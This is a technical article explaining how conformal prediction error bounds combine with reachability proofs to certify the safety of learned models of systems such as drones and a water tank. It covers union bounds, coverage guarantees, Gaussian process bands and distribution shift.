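The bound at step t is r_t = q/w_t. Because the weights add up to one, 1/q = 1/r₁ + … + 1/r_N, so minimizing q also minimizes the harmonic mean of the bounds, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. For two steps, bounds of 1 and 9 have a harmonic mean of 1.8, while bounds of 4 and 4 have one of 4. The optimizer would select 1 and 9, even though their ordinary average is larger. This suits a reachability problem in which the early steps are critical, but not one in which the danger comes at the end.

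An exact formulation of the problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every run and step to mark where each maximum occurs. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that they can drop these variables and require only that each run's score be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. This relaxation lets a score exceed the true maximum, but raising a score never lowers the quantile, so the optimal value stays the same. In one test, the relaxation cut the average solving time from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

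That test used a neural network to predict the positions of simulated pedestrians at 20 time steps over 2.5 seconds. Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 of the 646 calibration runs to choose the weights and the rest to set the threshold. With a target of 95%, the weighted score covered 95.6% of new runs on average, and the union bound covered 99.5%. The union bound allows a 0.25% failure probability per step, which here sets each step's threshold to the largest error in the calibration data. By the record-holder argument, the union bound's failure rate of about 0.55% implies that only three or four runs typically held all 20 records.

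In a second test, the network predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet at 25 time steps. Coverage was similar to that in the pedestrian test, at 95.3% for the weighted score and 99.3% for the union bound, but the weighted score shrank the prediction regions by less. This is probably because very large errors were rarer for the jet, which fits with the much smaller gap between the 1−α and 1−α/N quantiles. Overcoverage alone is therefore not enough to determine how much wider than necessary the union bound makes the regions.

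### From separate thresholds to one score

The effect on data requirements is largest when α is small. In a 2024 paper, Hashemi and colleagues computed a reach tube for a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables over 100 steps, with α = 0.0001. Their 2023 method would have given each of the 1,200 components a miscoverage of one in 12 million. At that level, the standard conformal rule needs almost 12 million calibration runs, but Hashemi and colleagues put the requirement at 24 million because the 2023 method used a stricter formula. Each run lasts five seconds, so even 12 million runs amount to almost two years of continuous flight.

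A single score needs 9,999 runs, or about 14 hours of flight. Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000 runs, so the threshold is the second-largest score. They then simulated 300,000 new flights, and 99.99% had a score within the threshold. All 10,000 flights they checked against the tube stayed inside it. That check is too small to confirm the guarantee by itself, since an exit probability of 0.0001 would produce only about one exit in that many flights.

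The scaling factors in this score play the same role as the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, but Hashemi and colleagues choose them to minimize the sum of the box's half-widths. This penalizes a wide component more than the harmonic mean does. Huang and colleagues scale with standard deviations instead, which requires no optimization. In their experiments, 100 calibration runs were enough for horizons of both 5 and 50 steps.

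### Rotating and shifting the error box

Scaling changes the widths of the error box but leaves it centred on zero and aligned with the state variables. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) removes both restrictions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

One method uses the training runs to compute the average residual and the principal directions for each time step. It subtracts this average from each residual and measures the remainder along the principal directions instead of the original axes. It then divides each resulting component by its largest value in the training data and takes the maximum over all components and steps as the score. Calibration on new runs works as before.

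In the tank example, the surrogate always predicts a temperature between 1.16 and 1.42 degrees too low. A symmetric threshold of 1.40 widened its interval from 3.31–4.05 degrees to 1.91–5.45 degrees. If the engineer first subtracts the average error of 1.29 degrees, the remaining errors are at most 0.13 degrees. The fifth largest of 100 is about 0.12, which gives a new interval of 4.48–5.46 degrees, almost exactly the real tank's range. This interval lies above the limit of 4.2 degrees, so the engineer can now conclude that, with probability at least 95%, the tank fails to cool below the limit.

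Rotating the error box helps when errors in different variables are related. Suppose the errors in two coordinates are nearly equal, so they fill a strip 0.2 wide along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The smallest box aligned with the axes has about eight times the area of the strip, while a rotated box fits it exactly.

On the earlier quadcopter problem, this method gave a visibly tighter tube at the same α of 0.0001 and with the same number of calibration runs. But Hashemi and colleagues also replaced the single large network with a small one for each time step, which allowed an exact reachability computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new score. In a longer test, they sampled a quadcopter's flight a thousand times per second and computed the tube for 4,501 steps. The single score used 20,000 calibration runs, while separate thresholds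 for all 54,012 components would have required about 540 million.

### When the union bound does just as well

In practice, the union bound can match or beat optimized time weights. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* compared the two on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and flying a drone, using α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration runs, with 100 of these set aside to choose the weights. The two methods mostly certified the same probability of safety, and the union bound did better for a drone moving in two dimensions.

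The researchers explain that their trained systems had similar errors at all time steps, so the best weights were almost equal, which they say corresponds to the union bound. Strictly, equal weights give the plain maximum score, which uses the whole α for a single event instead of dividing it among the time steps. Over 50 steps, the threshold for the maximum score would be the 90th largest of the 900 remaining scores, whereas the union bound would use the second-largest of 1,000 errors at each step. Similar errors over time explain why optimizing the weights gained little over the plain maximum, but not why the union bound performed about as well.

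Two other explanations are plausible. The errors may have had short tails, so that the second-largest value was not much larger than the 90th. Or the wider tubes may still have avoided the unsafe states, so that the extra width did not affect the certified probability. The case where the union bound did better is also possible in principle, because the optimizer minimizes the harmonic mean of the error bounds rather than maximizing the chance that the safety proof succeeds. It may have widened the tube at a step where the drone was close to an unsafe state.

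With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the union bound gives finite thresholds for at most 100 steps, so it would still have failed over longer horizons.

### Dividing α between regions

Waite and colleagues bound the error of a camera-based position estimate, using the union bound over regions of the state space instead of time steps. With M regions, each gets a miscoverage of α/M. A run's score in a region is its largest perception error while it is in that region. A run that breaks the error bound must do so in at least one region, so the probability that it breaks the bound anywhere is at most M × α/M = α.

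The allowed miscoverage α is divided among the regions but not among the time steps, because each score already takes the maximum over time. In the mountain car experiment, with seven regions and α = 0.05, each region was allowed a miscoverage of 1/140, which requires at least 139 calibration runs. Setting a separate threshold for each of the 90 time steps instead would have required 1,799. Using more regions lets the bounds follow the error more closely, but it reduces the miscoverage allowed in each region and so makes each threshold stricter.

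A run that never enters a region cannot break that region's bound, so the engineer can give it a score of zero there. If very few runs enter the region, its threshold may also be zero. The guarantee remains valid because the miscoverage for the region already covers the small probability of entering it. But the reachability tool will treat the camera as perfect in that region, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the camera works well there.

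*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) lets the shares of α differ between regions while keeping the same guarantee for the whole run. Suppose the average error size is 0.1 in region A and 1 in region B, and both have exponential tails, so that the threshold for a miscoverage of p is the average error times ln(1/p). Splitting α = 0.05 equally gives thresholds of 0.37 and 3.69. Giving ten elevenths of α to region B lowers its threshold to 3.09 and raises region A's to only 0.54. However, the smallest share determines how much data the engineer needs, so the minimum rises from 39 runs to 219.

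Geng and colleagues tested their method on the mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that estimates its state from laser measurements. On both, the method gave much smaller reachable sets than time-based weights did. Each additional region can create more branches in the reachability computation, so the method also includes an algorithm that merges overlapping branches.

A weighted maximum would also work for regions. The engineer could multiply each region's largest error by that region's weight and take the largest product as the run's score. The whole α would then apply to one event, and the minimum number of calibration runs would fall back to 19. As with time steps, the weights would have to come from data other than the calibration runs.

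### Separate sources of error

Sometimes an engineer cannot combine all the errors into one score, because the calibration data show only some of them. Huang and colleagues, for example, have to assume a limit on sensor noise. The noise exceeds this limit with probability at most α_v at any one step.

The guarantee requires the model's score to stay within its threshold and the sensor error to stay within its limit at all N+1 measurements, including the initial one. By the union bound, the true state stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − α − (N+1)α_v. With α = 0.05, α_v = 0.001 and 50 steps, this bound is only 89.9%. The sensor term grows with the horizon because α_v applies to each measurement separately. If the engineer knew the probability that the sensor stays within its limit for a whole run, the factor N+1 would disappear.

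To guarantee 95% coverage over five steps, Huang and colleagues allotted a failure probability of 0.04 to the model error and divided the remaining 0.01 equally among the six measurements. Using α = 0.04 instead of 0.05 made the model threshold stricter. Their calibration rule is more cautious than the standard one, and with 100 runs the threshold was the largest score instead of the second-largest.

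The sensor limit depended strongly on the shape of the noise. At equal variance, it was 1.7 standard deviations for uniform noise, 3.6 for Gaussian noise and 6.7 for Student-t noise, which produces more extreme values. Keeping the same total of 0.01 over 50 steps would require 4.1 standard deviations for Gaussian noise and more than 10 for Student-t noise. The limit for uniform noise would not change, because uniform noise is bounded. All test runs stayed inside the computed sets, which suggests the true failure probability was well below the 5% that the union bound allows.

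The same addition applies to software with several learned components. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) calibrates each component separately to output a set of possible answers. It then carries these sets through the rest of the program using abstract interpretation, which computes a sound overapproximation of the program's possible results. This step plays the same role as the reachability proof. Developers can calibrate a component once and use it in different programs, but the final sets can become very large as programs grow.

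When the whole program is available in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues carry the detector's uncertainty through the program, but also calibrate some intermediate results directly and keep only the answers that both methods allow. One of their programs counts the people near the left edge of a photograph. There were two, but the object detector found only one. Carrying the uncertainty through gave a range of one to three, direct calibration gave zero to two, and the overlap was one to two. The overlap contains the true answer only if both ranges do, so each range uses part of the allowed failure probability.

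### Checking several properties

Suppose a drone must avoid a building, stay below a maximum height and keep its speed within a limit. If all three properties hold throughout the same inflated tube, then they all hold for the run with probability at least 1−α, because the whole run stays inside the tube whenever E occurs. The engineer can check any number of properties against this tube without increasing the failure probability, including properties chosen after calibration.

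If each property has its own surrogate or score, each proof relies on a different event, and the failure probabilities add up. For ten properties with α = 0.05 each, the union bound guarantees only a 50% probability that all of them hold, and for twenty it gives no guarantee. The worst case occurs only if no run violates more than one property. If the failures were independent, all ten properties would hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but the engineer cannot multiply the probabilities without evidence of independence. To guarantee 95% for all ten, the engineer can set α = 0.005 for each, which raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 199.

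Properties can also use different values of α without their failure probabilities adding up, provided that the thresholds come from the same scores. Suppose the engineer uses α = 0.01 for avoiding the building and α = 0.05 for the speed limit. The first threshold is at least as large as the second, so any score that exceeds the first also exceeds the second. The probability that either property fails is therefore at most 5%, rather than the 6% obtained by adding the two values of α.

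### Why time windows cannot simply be chained

Applying a 50-step conformal guarantee with failure probability α twice in a row does not generally give a 100-step guarantee with failure probability 2α. The conformal guarantee covers only new runs that start in the same way as the calibration runs, and the second 50-step window starts from the inflated set at the end of the first.

Suppose 4% of a drone's calibration flights start beside a building, where turbulent air makes the surrogate's error larger than the threshold. All other flights start in an open field, and their errors are small. The bound holds for 96% of flights, which meets a 95% target. But if every flight is beside the building after 50 steps, when the second window starts, the bound fails in that window every time. Adding the 5% failure probabilities for the two windows would wrongly limit the overall failure rate to 10%.

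*A Program Logic for Union Bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule for when failure probabilities can be added. If one part of a program ends in a permitted state except with probability at most β₁, and the next part fails with probability at most β₂ from every permitted state, then running both in sequence fails with probability at most β₁ + β₂. A conformal bound doesn't guarantee the second condition because it is an average over starting states, so it may hold for most of them and fail completely for the rest.

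A Gaussian process band satisfies this kind of condition because it bounds the unknown dynamics at all states in a region at once. If the band is correct and the system has no other randomness, the band remains correct for every window in which the system stays in that region. The engineer therefore needs to count the band's failure probability only once, no matter how many windows there are.

With conformal prediction, the most direct solution is to record calibration runs that last all 100 steps. The surrogates in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* predict one step at a time, so they can run over any horizon without retraining, but each longer horizon still needs calibration runs of that length. The engineer can also restart the surrogate at the measured state after step 50, which keeps errors in the first half from building up in the second. The engineer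 then measures separate calibration errors for the second window, starting from the states that real runs reach at step 50, and can either add the two failure probabilities or use a single score for both windows to keep the total at α.

Some systems return to the same starting conditions, such as a robot that goes back to its dock after every job. If the starting states have the same distribution each time and nothing else changes, the 50-step guarantee applies to each job, and the failure probabilities add up. One hour contains 720 five-second jobs. To guarantee with 95% probability that all of them stay within the error bound, the engineer must set α to 1/14,400 per job, which requires at least 14,399 calibration runs.

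## What the stated probability is a probability of

So far, 95% has meant the probability that a new run stays within the error bound. The standard conformal guarantee averages this probability over the possible calibration runs, the starting points of the new run, and the noise that acts on it along the way. Once the engineer has computed a threshold, or knows where the next run will start, the probability may be quite different from 95%.

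### Averaging over starting states and noise

The water tank has no noise, so the starting temperature alone determines whether a run stays within the error bound. With the threshold of 1.40 degrees, all runs that start above about 10.91 degrees, and only those, break the bound. Coverage is therefore either 0% or 100% for any particular starting temperature, and the 95% is the share of starting temperatures for which the bound holds.

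In the opposite case, a drone always takes off from the same spot into random gusts, and the 95% is the share of gust patterns for which the bound holds. Most systems have both random starting states and random disturbances, and the conformal guarantee does not determine how the failures divide between them.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this average with conditional coverage, which requires a probability of at least 1−α for each input, which in reachability is the initial state. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. The calibration data will almost never contain a run from exactly a given initial state, so they cannot rule out that the bound fails there.

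An engineer can make the guarantee more specific by grouping the starting states. A drone with four launch sites could have a separate threshold for each, which requires at least 19 calibration runs per site at α = 0.05. The guarantee then holds on average within each site, but not for every position there.

### How much the coverage of a computed threshold varies

Calibration fixes q, and therefore the share of future runs that will stay within it, which is called the realised coverage. Marginal coverage means that the realised coverage averages at least 1−α over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded.

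In the tank example, the realised coverage depends on which starting temperatures are drawn. Suppose the engineer draws 100 of them at random between 9 and 11 degrees. The surrogate's error is proportional to the starting temperature, so the threshold, which is the fifth-largest error, comes from the run with the fifth-highest start. The realised coverage is the fraction of the range below that start. The threshold covers 95% of the range if that run started at 10.90 degrees, but only 91% if it started at 10.82 degrees.

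The same holds for any system whose scores have no ties. Replacing each score by the share of runs with smaller scores spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1 without changing their order, and conformal prediction uses only the order. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this to show that the realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for random shares. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives its two parameters as ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ and ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and connects the result to Samuel Wilks's classical tolerance limits. If ties are possible, coverage can only be higher.

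With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the parameters are 96 and 5. The average coverage is 95.05%, as before, and the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. One in twenty calibration sets gives a threshold that covers less than 91.1% of runs.

The fifth-largest of the 100 calibration scores has a 43.6% chance of covering less than 95% of all possible runs. This happens exactly when at most four of the calibration runs have scores among the largest 5% of all possible runs. Each run has a 0.05 probability of scoring that high, independently of the others, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, which gives the 43.6%. Huang and colleagues cite this figure as their reason for using a stricter rule.

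More calibration runs do not reduce this probability. With 1,000 runs it is about 48%, because the coverage is then distributed almost symmetrically around 95%. But the shortfalls become smaller. The standard deviation of the coverage falls to 0.7 percentage points, and 19 out of 20 calibration sets give a coverage of at least 93.8%.

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a looser bound that Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012. With probability at least 1−δ, the realised miscoverage exceeds α by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 100 and α = δ = 0.05, this bound is 17.2%, while the Beta distribution gives 8.9%. The formula is convenient for planning, but there is little reason to use it when a computer can evaluate the exact distribution.

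### A threshold that holds with confidence 1−δ

An engineer installing one threshold in one machine needs a guarantee for that threshold, not for the average over thresholds that other data would have produced. Training-conditional coverage guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the computed threshold covers at least a share 1−α of new runs. This is also called a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α.

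The same count of extreme runs gives the rule for setting the threshold. Let B(k) be the probability that at most k of the n calibration runs are extreme:

B(k) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) α^j (1−α)^{n−j},

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The engineer finds the largest k for which B(k) ≤ δ and uses the (k+1)-th largest score as the threshold. This threshold covers too few runs only if at most k calibration runs are extreme, which happens with probability at most δ.

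For n = 100 and α = 0.05, B(0) is 0.6%, B(1) is 3.7% and B(2) is 11.8%. If δ = 0.05, k = 1, so the threshold is the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest.

If even B(0) = (1−α)^n exceeds δ, no calibration score gives a bound with confidence 1−δ. The minimum number of runs is therefore ln δ / ln(1−α), rounded up. For α = δ = 0.05, this is 59 runs, compared with 19 for marginal coverage.

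| α | Marginal coverage | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 135 | 405 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 688 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 20,713 |

Raising confidence takes fewer additional samples than raising coverage. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies the minimum sample size by about seven, whereas making α fifty times smaller multiplies it by about fifty.

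Huang and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the calibration 1,000 times with new sets of 100 trajectories and measuring the coverage of every threshold on the same million test trajectories. The standard conformal threshold covered less than 95% of the test trajectories in 44.2% of the repetitions, and the stricter threshold did so in 3.7%. Both figures agree with the binomial calculation. With a horizon of 50 steps instead of 5, the stricter threshold covered less than 95% in 3.5% of repetitions.

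*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that the error from measuring coverage on a finite test set is negligible with at least a million test points. With only 1,000, that error would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, enough to put the measured coverage of many thresholds on the wrong side of 95%.

The stricter threshold makes the tube larger. In the five-variable system of Huang and colleagues, it increased the final set's volume by 39% with 59 calibration runs, 27% with 100, 6% with 1,000 and 3% with 5,000. A 27% increase in five dimensions is only about 5% in each direction, which seems a small enlargement in return for a guarantee about the threshold actually in use.

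The rule requires separate calibration data. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* points out that full conformal prediction, which does not set calibration data aside, cannot give this kind of guarantee.

### Combining α and δ into one number

Sometimes an engineer wants a single failure probability that accounts for randomness in both the calibration data and the new run. If the new run exceeds the error bound, then either the calibration data gave a threshold with too little coverage, which has probability at most δ, or the threshold had adequate coverage and the run exceeded it anyway, which has probability at most α. By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most α + δ.

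For α = δ = 0.05 this sum is 10%, but the actual figure is about 2%, because by exchangeability a new run exceeds the second-largest of 100 calibration scores with probability 2/101. The average coverage in the experiments of Huang and colleagues was 98.0%, which is consistent with this. The sum is higher because it counts an unlucky calibration set as a certain failure, although such a set usually gives a miscoverage only slightly above 5%.

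One can also derive a training-conditional guarantee from a marginal one. If the miscoverage averages at most 0.25% over calibration sets, it can exceed 5% for at most one set in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.25%. This argument works for any method with a marginal guarantee, but here it requires 399 calibration runs instead of 59.

The appropriate guarantee depends on who relies on it. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers each calibrate their own drone with 100 runs and the standard rule. A regulator looking at all their flights together will find that about 95% stay within their error bounds. But about 436 of the drones will do so less than 95% of the time, and for the owner of such a drone, this shortfall does not average out over repeated flights.

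Similar pairs of probabilities occur in other verification methods. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, model an automatic emergency braking system whose obstacle detector sometimes misses an obstacle. They use labelled data to estimate a confidence interval for each detection rate. A model checker then computes the lowest probability of safe braking over all rates inside the intervals. With high probability over the labelled data, this value is a lower bound on the true probability of safe braking. The bound is a probability over braking runs, so a designer who wants fewer collisions has to improve the detector or the controller. More labelled data would only improve the estimate.

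### How conformal, holdout and scenario guarantees correspond

The binomial formula for B(k) also underlies the holdout method and scenario optimization. The methods differ in which quantities the engineer fixes before seeing the data.

With conformal prediction, the engineer fixes α and δ, and the formula gives k, which determines the threshold. In scenario optimization with sample discarding, the engineer can instead fix the number of discarded runs. Dietrich and colleagues quote a general formula with an extra factor for the number of adjustable parameters. When the threshold is the only adjustable parameter, this factor is 1 and the condition becomes B(k) ≤ δ. In the holdout method, k is the number of violations in the data, and the engineer solves the formula for the violation probability.

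| Method | Fixed in advance | Result with 100 runs and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, binomial rule | α = 0.05 | Threshold is the second-largest score |
| Scenario optimization | One run to discard | Threshold is the second-largest score, violation probability at most 4.7% |
| Holdout method | The threshold | If one run violates it, violation probability at most 4.7% |

The correspondence also gives a second bound for the ordinary conformal threshold, the fifth-largest of 100 scores. This threshold's violation probability is at most 5% on average over calibration sets. Treating the threshold as a scenario problem with four discarded runs shows that its violation probability is also at most 8.9% with 95% confidence.

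Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than the other two methods to give a PAC guarantee, but their experiment doesn't quite support this. They used 1,047 samples of an oscillating system to adjust an ellipsoid, with α = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The conformal set shrank much more than the scenario set, and they attribute the difference to uncertainty about the coverage.

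Dietrich and colleagues set the conformal threshold by the marginal rule, which leaves 51 samples outside the set. At their confidence level, this guarantees only about 90% coverage, while the scenario set, which left out six samples, guaranteed 95%. With the binomial rule, conformal prediction would have used the same condition as scenario optimization. That condition allows 15 samples outside the set when solved exactly, but Dietrich and colleagues used an approximate formula, which gave six. The difference in their experiment therefore comes from the choice of rank rather than the method.

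Conformal and holdout guarantees are easy to confuse when the score has only two values. Suppose an engineer scores each of 59 test flights as 1 if the drone crashes and 0 otherwise, with α = δ = 0.05. The binomial rule selects the largest score as the threshold. If no flight crashes, the threshold is 0, so the conformal prediction for the next flight is "no crash". If any flight crashes, the threshold is 1, so the prediction is "crash or no crash", which is always correct but uninformative.

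Coppola and Mazo (2025) point out in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the conformal theorem's guarantee covers the whole procedure, including these empty predictions. If the true crash probability is 10%, only 0.2% of data sets lead to the prediction "no crash". The other 99.8% lead to the empty prediction, which is why the procedure meets its 95% confidence.

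The holdout method gives a usable bound in either case. With one crash in 59 flights, the crash probability is at most 7.8% with 95% confidence. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial intervals of this kind for safety certification and argue that several published methods misread the conformal theorem. One mistake they identify is setting the conformal level from the observed number of violations, although the theorem requires the engineer to fix it before seeing the data.

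### Coverage of runs and bands around the dynamics

With probability at least 1−δ, a Gaussian process band is correct at every state in a region at once. If it is correct, and the system has no other randomness, the proved result holds for every run that the proof considers, wherever the run starts. If the band is wrong at some states, no run has a guarantee, although runs that avoid those states still satisfy the result.

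This makes a large difference over many runs. Suppose an engineer deploys a drone for 1,000 flights, using either a threshold with a realised coverage of exactly 95% or a band with δ = 0.05.

With the threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 flights will break the error bound. If the flights are independent, the number will probably be between 36 and 64, and the chance that no flight breaks the bound is practically zero. With the band, there is at least a 95% chance that no flight breaks the bound. The remaining cases, at most 5%, come from unlucky data sets, and in those all 1,000 flights could break it. The expected number of flights that break the bound is at most 50 with either method.

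An operator who can tolerate occasional failures may prefer the threshold, because a failure rate well above 5% would soon show up in the flight records. If a single failure would be catastrophic, an operator would prefer the band, provided its assumptions are credible.

Conformal prediction can also cover all 1,000 flights at once with 95% probability, as with the docking robot's 720 jobs, but this takes at least 19,000 calibration runs.

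The probability attached to a Gaussian process band can mean two things. In the Bayesian version, the engineer assumes that the unknown dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) derives a band from this assumption by bounding the error at each point of a fine grid over the region, then using the continuity of the functions to extend the bound to the states in between.

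The union bound over the grid determines the width of the band. A Gaussian variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−c²/2). For a million grid points and δ = 0.05, c = √(2 ln(10⁶/0.05)), or about 5.8, is therefore enough, compared with 1.96 for a single point. Allowing for the states between grid points widens the band slightly more.

Here the 95% refers to a population of possible systems. If the engineer drew many systems from the assumed distribution and collected data from each, at least 95% of the resulting bands would be correct. But a particular drone has only one set of dynamics. If the engineer's prior assumes that forces vary smoothly with height, and the real forces change abruptly close to the ground, the band for this drone could be wrong for almost every data set. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application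 to Safe Control* (2019) makes this dependence on the prior explicit, using the assumed distribution even to derive the limit on how fast the unknown function can change.

The other version treats the dynamics as a fixed unknown function and takes the probability over the measurement noise. If the engineer repeatedly collected data from the same drone and computed a band each time, at least 95% of the bands would be correct. This is closer to training-conditional coverage, which also refers to repeated data from one system. But the engineer has to assume an upper limit B on the function's norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or less regular.

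*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) uses a band of this kind. With its confidence level rewritten as 1−δ, the error at every state is at most the estimated standard deviation at that state multiplied by

B + √(ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

K is the matrix of assumed correlations between the measured states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a parameter for the noise level. The determinant grows as the measurements become more informative, but the standard deviation usually shrinks faster. δ enters only through a logarithm under a square root, so making δ much smaller widens the bound only slightly here too. B, the assumed norm, adds directly to the multiplier. If the true norm is larger, the guarantee does not apply at any value of δ.

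The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bands for robust safety guarantees. It also notes that these bands work less well for very smooth kernels (a kernel sets the correlations between function values at different inputs), because a smoother kernel allows a smaller class of functions. The Bayesian assumption allows a larger class, but the engineer has to know the prior distribution.

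The engineer also has to choose the kernel's settings, such as the distance over which states have similar dynamics. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) widens the band to cover a range of settings. Under the Bayesian assumption, the data help narrow this range, and the chance that the true settings lie outside it adds to the failure probability. The non-Bayesian version has no equally clear way to narrow the range.

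### Testing a bound that multiplies probabilities

Theorem 1 of *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* combines conformal prediction, reachability and a sample of initial states in one formula. Its goal is a lower bound on the probability that a run from a random initial state is safe. The method draws m initial states, computes an inflated tube from each, and counts the number V whose tube avoids all unsafe states. The bound is

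(V/m − √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))) × (1−α) × (1−δ).

The first factor estimates the share of initial states with a safe tube, minus an allowance for sampling error. The other two account for runs that leave their tubes and for an unrepresentative sample of initial states. The product is not a valid lower bound under the guarantee that split conformal prediction provides, although each factor looks reasonable.

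The theorem's proof needs the real run to stay inside its tube with probability at least 1−α from every fixed initial state. The printed premise instead applies this bound to the event that the tube avoids the unsafe states, which the method checks for each tube. Split conformal prediction guarantees that the run stays inside its tube with probability at least 1−α only on average over initial states, as the water tank example shows.

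Without the stronger premise, multiplying by 1−α can overstate the probability of safety. Suppose half of all initial states have a safe tube and α = 0.1. Ignoring sampling error and the factor 1−δ, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But the 10% of runs that leave their tubes may all come from the half with safe tubes. If those runs and all runs from the other half end in a collision, only 40% of runs are safe.

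If a share v of initial states have safe tubes, the guaranteed probability of safety is v − α. The product v(1−α) is larger by α(1−v), so the gap disappears as v approaches 1. The product is valid if leaving the tube is no more common from initial states with safe tubes than from the others. This may often be true, since a drone that starts in a difficult place is likely to have both a less accurate prediction and an obstacle nearby. But it is an additional assumption that the conformal guarantee does not imply.

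Even after multiplication by 1−δ, the bound still needs the words "with confidence 1−δ", because V depends on which initial states the engineer draws. The true probability of safety is fixed, and no constant discount can ensure that the estimate stays below that probability for every draw. Suppose 60% of initial states have safe tubes, the true probability of safety is 50%, and the engineer draws 20 initial states. The chance that all 20 have safe tubes is about 4 in 100,000. If that happens, the formula with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives 59.5%, which is above the true 50%.

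*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, handled the confidence level correctly. It verified camera-based controllers for vehicles with known dynamics, used the same estimate of the share of safe initial states, and stated that the estimate holds "with probability at least 1−δ". Because the dynamics were known, it needed no factor for the error of a learned model. The 2026 theorem added that factor and also turned the confidence level into a factor. The only known version of the 2026 paper, dated 3 February 2026, contains the theorem in this form.

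The experiments used m = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which give a sampling allowance of 3.0 percentage points. With these values, subtracting both the allowance and α from V/m gives a smaller number than the printed formula when fewer than about 72% of the sampled tubes are safe, and a larger one otherwise. The printed formula is therefore too optimistic for policies that are hard to verify. For a policy with safe tubes from nearly every initial state, the unnecessary factor 1−δ lowers the result by more than the mistake raises it, so the paper's strongest results probably stand.

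A corrected bound needs one confidence level for the calibration data and another for the sample of initial states. If each has a failure probability of 0.025, the total confidence is 95%. For the calibration, the binomial rule selects the 82nd largest of 1,000 scores instead of the 100th. This makes the tubes slightly wider, and a few may no longer be safe.

Counting safe tubes is a holdout problem, because the threshold is already fixed when the engineer draws the initial states. If all 2,000 tubes are safe, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the share of initial states with unsafe tubes. The probability of a safe run is then at least 1 − 0.0018 − 0.1, or 89.8%, with 95% confidence. The printed formula gives 82.9% for the same count.

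## When the deployed system differs from the calibration runs

The reachability proof covers every starting state in the initial set, but the error bound covers only new runs from the distribution that produced the calibration runs, whether its coverage is marginal or training-conditional. The combined guarantee relies on both the proof and the bound, so its probability applies only to runs from that distribution.

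The tank's calibration runs started at temperatures spread evenly between 9 and 11 degrees. Suppose a user always starts the tank at exactly 11 degrees. That temperature is in the initial set, so the proof covers it, but the surrogate's error there is 1.42 degrees, which exceeds the threshold. Every run then ends just above the inflated interval, even though the proof and the calibration are both correct.

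The analyst usually chooses the calibration distribution. The 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues allows any distribution of initial states, but in practice they assume a uniform or truncated Gaussian one. For their quadcopter, they drew each position and velocity component uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 and set all angles and rotation rates to zero. Their 99.99% probability therefore applies only to flights whose initial states are drawn this way.

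A uniform distribution also rarely produces extreme combinations of starting values. With five state variables, the chance that all five start in the outermost tenth of their ranges (a twentieth at each end) is 1 in 100,000. A calibration set of 100 runs will almost certainly contain none of these starts, although the reachability proof covers every one.

### Which half each change affects

The proof depends on the limits the engineer assumed for initial states and control inputs, but not on how often each value occurs.

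| Change | Reachability proof | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states inside the initial set | Still applies | Probability may change |
| Starting states outside the initial set | No longer applies | Probability may change |
| New controller, inputs within the assumed limits | Still applies | Probability may change |
| New controller, inputs beyond those limits | No longer applies | Probability may change |
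| Simulator replaced by hardware, or stronger wind | Still applies | Probability may change |

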